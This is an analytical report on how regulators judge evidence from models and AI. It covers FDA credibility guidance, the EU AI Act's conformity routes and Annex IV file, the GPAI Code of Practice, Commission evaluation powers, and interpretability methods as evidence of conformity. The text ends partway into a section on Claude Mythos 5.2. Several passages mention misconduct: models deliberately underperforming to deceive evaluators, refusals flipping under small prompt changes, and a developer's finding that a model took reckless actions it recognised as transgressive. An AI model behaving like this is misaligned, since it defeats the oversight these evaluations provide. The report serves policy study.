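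V&V 40 calls the weight of the model's output in a decision "model influence" and the harm from a wrong answer "decision consequence". Together they determine the model risk, which the company uses to decide how rigorous to be on 13 points, such as the size of the numerical errors and how closely the validation samples resemble the real device. Two of the 13 concern whether the validation tests are relevant to the intended use. Boeing's simulator trials of MCAS would have rated poorly on those two because they left out the other alerts.

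In November 2023 the FDA built on V&V 40 with final guidance on simulations in medical device submissions. The guidance describes eight kinds of evidence for a model's credibility, including comparisons with bench tests and with patient data. It covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms but not purely data-driven ones, such as most machine learning models. This distinction makes sense because the physics of metal fatigue gives some grounds to trust a stent model on a size that nobody has tested, while there are much weaker grounds to trust a purely data-driven model outside the data it learned from.

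The FDA is also making more room for simulations in drug testing. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces "animal studies" in its drug regulations with "nonclinical studies", a term that includes computer models. According to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections and withdraws it. The FDA (2026) said the rule does not change the standard of evidence. It also launched a database with 25 examples of alternative methods from past reviews. An entry does not mean the method is approved for general use, since a model that worked well for one question may be useless for another.

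### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) extends the same approach to AI that produces evidence about drugs. The draft borrows its main concepts from V&V 40, although the engineers who wrote V&V 40 had physics-based models in mind. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
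2. Define the context of use: what the model does, and whether other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk from the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Write a plan to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

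The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials all participants spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants so it can send them home. Drug B comes in vials, and the manufacturer wants to use an AI model to check the fill level of every vial from camera images.

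| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The company has to rate the decision consequence without regard to the model, because a wrongly filled vial is equally harmful whether a camera or a person missed it. It can, however, reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, as the manufacturer of drug B does with its samples.

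The samples catch frequent errors much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose staff measure 50 vials from each batch. If a faulty nozzle underfills one vial in ten and the model misses them all, the sample will include at least one with a probability of 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the model misses occasional faults that affect one vial in a thousand, the probability is only about 5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The model is practically the only check on these occasional faults, so its influence is closer to high than to low. A reviewer would need to ask which errors the other evidence could catch before accepting a lower influence rating.

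The plan in step 4 describes the model, the data used to develop it, how it was trained, and how the company will test it. As with AI-enabled devices, the FDA wants confidence intervals and test data that is separate from the development data. The company has to justify any overlap. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

The FDA may ask for all of this and more for high-risk models, and for very little for some low-risk ones. The draft sets no pass marks. For drug A, a company might test the model on 300 participants it rates as low-risk and find that none has the reaction. The true rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no reactions among 300 people (0.99³⁰⁰). Whether 1 per cent is acceptable for a life-threatening reaction is a medical judgement that the company and the FDA would have to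 make before the test.

If the model falls short in step 7, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or improve it with more data, add controls against the risk, change the modelling approach, or give up or revise the use. Aviation rules also allow the first option when a company's analyser cannot reach TQL-4.

As with EASA's risk classes, the company makes the first proposal on influence and consequence. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the plan with it before they start. But the agency may not receive the final report, because in some cases the company can keep it and show it on request, for instance during an inspection.

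The draft does not cover AI that only helps write a submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. This exclusion is reasonable for a tool that corrects the English, but it is harder to apply to one that drafts the analysis of the results, because omitting an awkward finding changes what the reviewer sees.

### Status of the draft

The guidance was still a draft at the end of June 2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page, and news coverage up to November did not report a final version. The final title may not include "artificial intelligence", since federal agencies are now replacing the term with "super intelligence" under a presidential order, according to the FDA's website (FDA, 2026).

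The draft is still a fair guide to what the FDA does. When it came out, the FDA (2025) said the approach was consistent with how its staff already reviewed applications that involved AI. They had seen more than 500 such applications since 2016, and a former official later put the number at over 800, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Several senior officials responsible for AI left the FDA in 2026, but PharmaVoice reported in July that the agency's policy on companies' use of AI had not changed.

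The FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft. PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, wanted it to define "model" and to distinguish between models with different degrees of autonomy. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft at the FDA and now advises companies, told the health technology reporter Trang that the FDA had meant to be flexible, but that companies were reading the text in the most conservative way possible. Both problems could come from the lack of pass marks, which leaves a cautious company unsure when it has done enough.

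### Human review of AI output

The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, covers software that a medical device company uses to run its factory or quality system. The company decides whether a failure of the software could foreseeably make a device unsafe. If so, the software needs more rigorous testing, often with scripted test cases. Otherwise, engineers may simply try it out and record what they find. This approach depends on what the software does, not how it works, so it seems to apply to AI tools as well.

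The FDA has insisted on human review of AI output in drug manufacturing. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The letter required an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The article notes that the FDA did not specify how thorough the review must be, or whether a company could review less once it had shown that a tool was reliable.

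In tool qualification terms, the FDA was treating the AI as an unqualified tool whose output somebody must verify. This works less well for omissions than for mistakes on the page, such as a wrong temperature in a procedure. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that when inspectors found gaps in this company's process validation, its representatives said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. A reviewer can notice a missing requirement only if she already knows it exists, so the review helps little if the company bought the AI to make up for expertise it lacked. The same problem arises when an employee signs a safety analysis that an AI developer's pipeline drafted.

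### Fixed and deterministic models

In July 2025, the European Commission published draft rules on the use of AI in medicine factories as Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice. The draft allows only static and deterministic models for critical tasks, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model does not keep learning while in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, but they may use them for other tasks if trained staff take responsibility for checking the output.

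A permitted model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company has to keep the test data away from the model's developers. For critical tasks, it also has to record which input features led to each decision, for example with a heat map over the image of a vial. The model should also output a confidence score, so that staff can treat unclear cases as undecided.

EASA has set a similar limit for AI in aviation. Its March 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, but only if the developer completes the training before the system goes into service. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement, which they cannot do with the millions of parameters in a trained network. EASA would instead have them show that the training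 data were suitable, that the model performs well on data not used in training, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

Regulators have two practical reasons to want fixed, deterministic models. First, a test result applies only to the version tested, so if a model retrains itself overnight, the previous day's evidence is about a different tool. Second, inspectors need to reproduce results. If a model misjudges a particular vial in one run out of ten, an inspector who repeats the check once has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the right answer and concluding that nothing is wrong.

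The FDA's draft guidance on drugs is more permissive than the EU's approach. It accepts that some models in drug factories may change without human intervention, and asks the manufacturer to monitor their performance and repeat parts of the credibility plan when a change matters. This allows models that improve with use, but relies on the manufacturer to notice every harmful change. For critical tasks, the EU's approach is easier to inspect.

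Even a fixed model can be hard to predict on new inputs. A network that always gives the same output for the same image may still give a very different one if a few pixels change. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent after minor changes to the prompt's format. Mathematicians can prove how a small network will behave across a range of inputs, but according to Levy and Perl the computation becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and the largest language models have far more.

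An alternative is to estimate the error rate statistically. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and that a tool called RoMA check whether a model meets it. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs them through the model, and uses the spread of the model's confidence scores to estimate how often a random change would cause an error. On networks of 300 neurons, small enough to calculate the exact answer, its estimates were within one percentage point of that answer. The method depends on the scores following a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that they do not always do so. RoMA also tests random changes, rather than changes chosen to cause errors. Because RoMA could miss an error, by the logic of DO-330 it would itself need qualification before anyone relied on its results without a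 further check.

The FDA is considering examining the models in generative AI medical devices somewhat like trainee doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA paper from August assumes that nobody can test every input such a device might receive. It suggests a broad test of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, followed by confirmation under real or realistic conditions. The paper does not commit the FDA to anything, and it concerns products rather than the tools that produce evidence about them. A similar examination of a tool could show that it is usually right, but a company that drops its other checks also needs to know how often, and on which inputs, the tool is wrong.

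## What the EU AI Act accepts from AI developers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models that many of them contain. A program that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system under the Act, so its developer has to put it through a conformity assessment much like the ones for toys and pacemakers. The large language model it uses may also be part of many other products, and the model's developer does not receive a certificate for it. If the model is among the most capable, its developer has to assess and document the risks, and the European Commission can examine the model itself. A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own language model may have to follow both sets of rules.

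The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act defines two groups of high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

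The *Article 43* page of the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act gives the conformity assessment route for each kind of system. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

| System | Route | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
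| Other biometrics | Annex VII | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

In seven of the eight areas, nobody outside the company has to examine the file before the system goes on sale. The program for ranking job applicants falls into one of these seven areas. If its developer finds the internal components that penalise older applicants and reports them in the file, the first outsider to read that report may be an official who asks for it years later.

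The Commission can move any of the seven areas to Annex VII. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies for the extra work.

The provider also makes the first decision on whether its system is high-risk. It can conclude that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. It must then document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to a national authority on request. This exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a program that scores applicants on their personal characteristics does not qualify.

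### Self-assessment under Annex VI

The provider's own assessment has three steps:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. The system covers how the company designs and tests its AI, manages data and handles incidents.
2. It checks the technical documentation against the requirements for the AI system, which concern risk management, data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
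3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and keeps the file for ten years. This procedure is close to module A in the EU's general framework, but it also requires a quality system.

The third step is a sensible precaution against files that describe a process the company did not follow. But the company's own employees do this check, and Annex VI does not require them to be independent of the developers. Good laboratory practice does require a quality assurance unit to have comparable independence.

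### What a notified body can demand under Annex VII

Suppose a company sells software that reads the emotions of people watching test advertisements from their faces. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so unless the company has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it needs a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessment goes like this:

1. The company applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. It therefore cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable answer.
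2. The notified body assesses the company's quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its task.
4. It can require more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data break the rules, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again.
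6. It audits the company periodically and can test the certified system again. It also assesses any change that could affect compliance.

The fourth step requires the notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's, which is more than TÜV Rheinland had to do for PIP's breast implants. But the notified body has no such duty if the file looks satisfactory, as PIP's did. Annex VII also does not mention unannounced visits.

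Access to the model is much harder to get than access to the data. The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the body gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

These conditions protect the company's most valuable asset and, for many questions, do little to hinder the assessment. A notified body can measure how often the software mistakes fear for surprise by running it on new faces, without seeing the parameters. The conditions are a greater obstacle when the company attributes the software's behaviour to particular components, because checking that explanation requires switching those components off. The company could reply that the results on new faces already show whether the software is accurate enough, so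 access to the model is unnecessary.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the developer cannot choose its assessor.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the original file do not require a new assessment, as with the FDA's change control plans.

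### The file in Annex IV

Both routes depend on the same technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain, where applicable:

- a general description of the system, with its purpose, versions, hardware and user interface;
- how the provider developed it, including any models or tools from other companies, the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and what the system optimises for;
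- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the validation and testing procedures, the data and metrics used, and the test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign;
- the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity;
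- the reasons why the performance metrics suit this system;
- the risk management system, changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale;
- the standards applied, or a detailed description of the provider's own solutions, and a copy of the declaration of conformity.

Test logs partly fill the general EU framework's gap on raw data, because an inspector can compare a log of 5,000 test images with a report that covers only 4,600. But the Annex does not define a test log or require it to include abandoned runs, so a company that tested 20 versions might log only the last.

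Annex IV names no interpretability method. The closest items it lists are the general logic of the algorithms, the "relevance of the different parameters" and the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. The last item covers, for example, helping a recruiter understand what a score of 71 means, which a company can do without looking inside the model. A provider may add an analysis of the model's internal circuits, but whether that analysis can support a statement in the file is a separate question.

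The Annex also has no equivalent of tool qualification. The provider has to describe its tests and justify its metrics, but doesn't have to show that the software which generated or graded those tests is reliable. A notified body could ask for that as further evidence, but under Annex VI the provider does the assessment itself, without a notified body.

Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. For a product such as a medical device, the manufacturer draws up one file for both the AI Act and the product law. The European Commission can amend Annex IV as technology advances, so it could add interpretability results or tool qualification without new legislation.

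### The missing standards

Like other EU product laws, the Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing harmonised standards that are supposed to supply the details.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a standard needs a test that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results, which is difficult because an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Two laboratories could test the same system and measure its accuracy at 93 and 91 per cent without either making a mistake. The paper suggests that standards should require measured properties to be stable within set limits, rather than identical outputs, and that laboratories should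 report how much their results vary.

They also argue that a general AI standard cannot set pass thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable when filtering online comments could be disastrous in a diagnosis. General standards would therefore describe the methods, and separate standards for medicine or transport would set the thresholds. Until those exist, a general standard might specify how to measure accuracy but not how much is enough.

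Bisconti and Galisai write that, for many AI systems, nobody can explain the model's inner workings in a way that engineers accept as proof of safety, and they do not expect this to change soon. They conclude that the evidence for these systems has to come from tests, statistics and a structured argument that connects the two.

The standards are late. The committee's draft on quality management was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A company that has no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply cannot assess its own biometric system, so the emotion-recognition company would have to use Annex VII. Once the standards are available, it can do without the notified body if it applies them in full.

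A standard in this area changes both what the evidence has to show and who judges it. Letting the company judge its own evidence is reasonable if the standard sets precise tests and pass marks, because little is left to judge. But if the standard mostly describes processes, the company will be judging its own borderline results.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The new compliance dates are 2 December 2027 for providers of systems in the eight Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for providers of AI in Annex I products.

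Systems already on sale by then are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first copy of its recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also benefits those that rush a system onto the market and then leave it unchanged.

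The amendments narrow the term "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts, and a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts whatever the provider says it is for, so authorities can apply the rules even if a provider words its stated purpose to avoid them.

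Another change concerns products whose makers can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. According to a recital, part of the introduction that explains a law's purpose, containing high-risk AI does not automatically mean that a product needs third-party assessment. The operative text of Article 43 confirms this, with one condition. A toy maker, for example, can normally declare conformity itself if it follows the harmonised standards for toys. If the toy contains a high-risk AI component, the maker keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As long as no such standards or specifications exist, the maker needs a notified body.

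The notified body that reviews a medical device will also assess its AI, with the same powers over data, tests and model access as under Annex VII. If the Commission's device reform moves diagnostic software into class I, that software would no longer need outside review. It would also stop being high-risk under the Annex I test, so the AI requirements would no longer apply to it.

Notified bodies that already work under product laws may assess AI under their existing designation, provided that their independence, competence and AI expertise have been checked. According to a recital, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The article itself requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but does not say that the power then ends. The duties for these products start in August 2028. Because the recital and the article differ, a body whose application was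 still pending then could not be sure whether its certificates were valid.

This system no longer covers machinery. The Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028, in an arrangement similar to aviation's. For other products, it has until August 2027 to identify which of the Act's duties it can limit because the products' own laws already give equal protection.

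The amendments also make the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as Annex I products. The office also becomes responsible for systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. If any of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. In practice this should mainly affect biometric systems, since providers assess the other Annex III uses themselves.

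Under the published text, the Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task from one that does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly. As in the Gujarat experiment, the company no longer picks its assessor, but there is no central fund and no back-checking. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) differs from the published text in describing the AI Office as performing the assessments itself.

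### Model reports for general-purpose models

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

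The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

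A signatory has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, though it can sometimes send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The report contains:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it and how it expects people to use it;
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
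- how it identified, analysed and reduced each risk, with the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. In this respect, the most capable models are subject to a lighter procedure than emotion-recognition software, which a notified body must certify before it can be sold.

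The random samples are a good idea because they let the AI Office see what the model wrote, not just a score, but five is very few. Suppose an automated grader wrongly marks one dangerous answer in ten as harmless, and the samples all come from the dangerous answers it graded. Five samples would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of its mistakes (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 would have a chance of over 99 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it will do so only if it suspects a problem or makes a habit of asking.

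### The Code's standards for evaluations

An appendix to the Code sets standards for evaluations. They must have internal validity, meaning that the result measures what happened in the test and is not due to a flaw such as test questions appearing in the training data. They must also have external validity, meaning that the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Other people must be able to reproduce the evaluations.

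Testers also have to draw out what the model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus may still be able to do so, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. The Code therefore expects testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers need expertise in both AI evaluation and the relevant risk area, such as biology. They also need enough computing power, engineering support and time, for example at least 20 working days. Where the evaluation requires it, they should have access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A notified body under Annex VII could request the same access only after exhausting its other options.

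These standards describe good tests but set no pass marks. Each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk and explains them to the AI Office.

### External evaluators and the two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. The Act does not require external evaluators, so a company that has not signed the Code could try to use internal tests alone to show compliance.

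A signatory can do without external evaluators in two cases, one of which is that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks for the risk, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase that risk.

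This exemption works much like the FDA's 510(k) route, with the reference model as the predicate. It saves evaluators from repeating weeks of work for a minor update. But the company runs the comparison itself, and a benchmark measures only the abilities its designers thought of. If a new model is no better at answering biology questions but much better at carrying out long tasks without help, a question-and-answer benchmark would miss that important improvement.

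The other exemption applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators may be scarce in such a young field, but the company can also be partly responsible for not finding one, since a low fee or a two-week deadline would put off the best candidates.

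The company chooses and pays the evaluator even when neither exemption applies. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators who say that developers give them inconsistent access and often days rather than weeks to do their work. If that continues, the AI Office can use the Code's figure of 20 working days to judge the evaluation time reported in the Model Report.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission does not have to rely on these reports. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents and information it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the board of member states, and it may discuss the company's internal tests and safeguards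 with the company before requesting access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the access that the Commission can request. It can request access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can request every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and the company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

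A company could evade scrutiny by giving evaluators only a public interface whose filters block dangerous answers, so that they test the filters instead of the model. Employee-level access prevents this and lets evaluators repeat the company's own experiments, including those in an interpretability report.

The Commission can also have the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. If the company could read the test questions, it could train the model to answer them well, and the next evaluation would measure little more than that training. However, a company that disputes the results then has no record of its own to compare with them, so the Commission would need to keep careful logs itself.

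Independent experts can do the work on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can select them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the company or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically exclude an expert. If it did, there might be nobody to appoint, because many of the people who know how to test these models learned by testing them for the developers. Companies may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts about independence arise.

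| | Notified body (Annex VII) | External evaluator (Code) | Commission's expert (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Usually the provider | The provider | The Commission |
| When | Before sale | Normally before release, unless an exemption applies | When the Commission decides |
| Access to the model | Parameters only as a last resort | Adequate for the evaluation | Up to employee level or further |
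| Possible outcome | Certificate or refusal | Report for the provider and the AI Office | Evidence for orders or fines |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give the Commission access to the model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

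These powers are only a few months old, and the Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation or an access decision under Article 92. It has been preparing to use them, however. According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI Office has contracted METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to help with methods of assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The contract is one of five lots on different systemic risks. METR also evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the Commission would have to weigh those relationships before appointing it as an independent expert.

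### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

The EU is unusual in having such powers. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions where no developer of the most advanced models is based, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, in sixteen of the jurisdictions. Ninety of these allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they allow either.

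Only six of the 136 are binding law, and only two of those, the EU's duty for models with systemic risk and South Korea's AI law, require a model's developer to evaluate it. Where third parties are involved, older rules often require it. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as it might for any other supplier.

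These figures count provisions, so a sentence in a national strategy counts the same as an article of the AI Act. They also leave out China and the United States, where companies build most of the leading models, and so exclude American laws on AI audits. The survey therefore cannot show how much self-assessment takes place in practice, but it shows that legislators and officials with very different legal traditions have mostly started from the developer's own evidence, as product regulators did before them.

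Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many advanced models, but companies choose which ones to submit, and the institute cannot order changes if a model performs badly. Safety testing is the most common method in the survey, with 21 provisions. Even a body that can order changes needs a standard for judging test results, and the great majority of provisions that name a test give no threshold for passing it.

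## Interpretability reports as evidence of conformity

An interpretability report in a developer's Annex IV file would draw on mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour, and how. Their measurements can be very precise, but conclusions about the product based on those measurements are much less reliable, and two competent analysts who study the same model may reach different conclusions.

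### From activations to a safety claim

Interpretability reports are based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. For example, the developer of the program that ranks job applicants wants to state in the file that the program does not mark down applicants over 50, and could support this with probes, feature dictionaries, circuits or interventions.

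A probe is a small classifier that reads one fact from the activations. To build one, the developer runs 10,000 CVs through the program, records the activations and trains the classifier to pick out the applicants over 50. If it does this well on new CVs, the activations contain information about age. That does not show that the program uses the information, since a graduation date will leave some trace in the activations even if the ranking ignores it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because the program may store age in a form too complicated for a small classifier to read. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends following every probe with an experiment that changes the activations.

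A feature dictionary splits the activations into parts and gives each part a name. It usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, out of many thousands:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Analysts name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, describes a dictionary built from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The dictionary's features include "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

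Feature names are interpretations. If the "guilt" feature is active, the model's activations resemble those produced by other texts about guilt. This is a weaker finding than one that the model knows it is doing wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded from its interpretability analyses that Claude Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless for a user. An active feature with a fitting name is not enough to support such a conclusion. An analyst also needs further evidence, for example that suppressing the feature changes what the model does.

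An inactive feature is also hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues warn of absorption, in which a feature fails to respond to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. A feature named "older applicant" might respond to 80 of 100 CVs from people over 50 and miss the other 20 because a separate feature for 1980s graduation dates covers them. The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model with different random starting points, and only about 30 per cent of the features in one large dictionary reappeared.

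A circuit is a part of the network that, in the analyst's view, carries out a particular task. Analysts often look for one by activation patching. For example, the developer takes a CV with a graduation year of 2015, which scores 71, and changes the year to 1985, which lowers the score to 58. It then runs the 1985 version again but copies in the activations of one component from the 2015 run. If the score rises to 66, that component has restored 8 of the 13 lost points and is a candidate for the circuit. The score for a component k is

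Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(unpatched run),

where F is whatever the analyst has chosen to measure. According to Lan and colleagues, a different choice of F can reverse the ranking of the components, and a different way of altering the input can produce spurious scores. They add that high scores are not enough, because the analyst also has to check that the circuit works less well without each of its components.

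In an intervention, the developer changes the activations and observes the program's behaviour. The developer might switch off the suspected components, rerun 2,000 CVs and find that applicants over 50 rise by four places on average. This comes closest to the evidence required for the file, because it shows that the components affect the ranking of those CVs. Age may also affect the ranking in ways the intervention does not reveal.

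All of this evidence is better at showing that a mechanism is present than that it is absent. A developer that finds components which penalise older applicants has found a flaw. Finding none can show that the program is fair, but only if the search would probably have detected such components had they existed.

### White-box scores for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" as practical tools for investigating the model. By November it was using such methods to produce a headline statistic about Claude Mythos 5.2.

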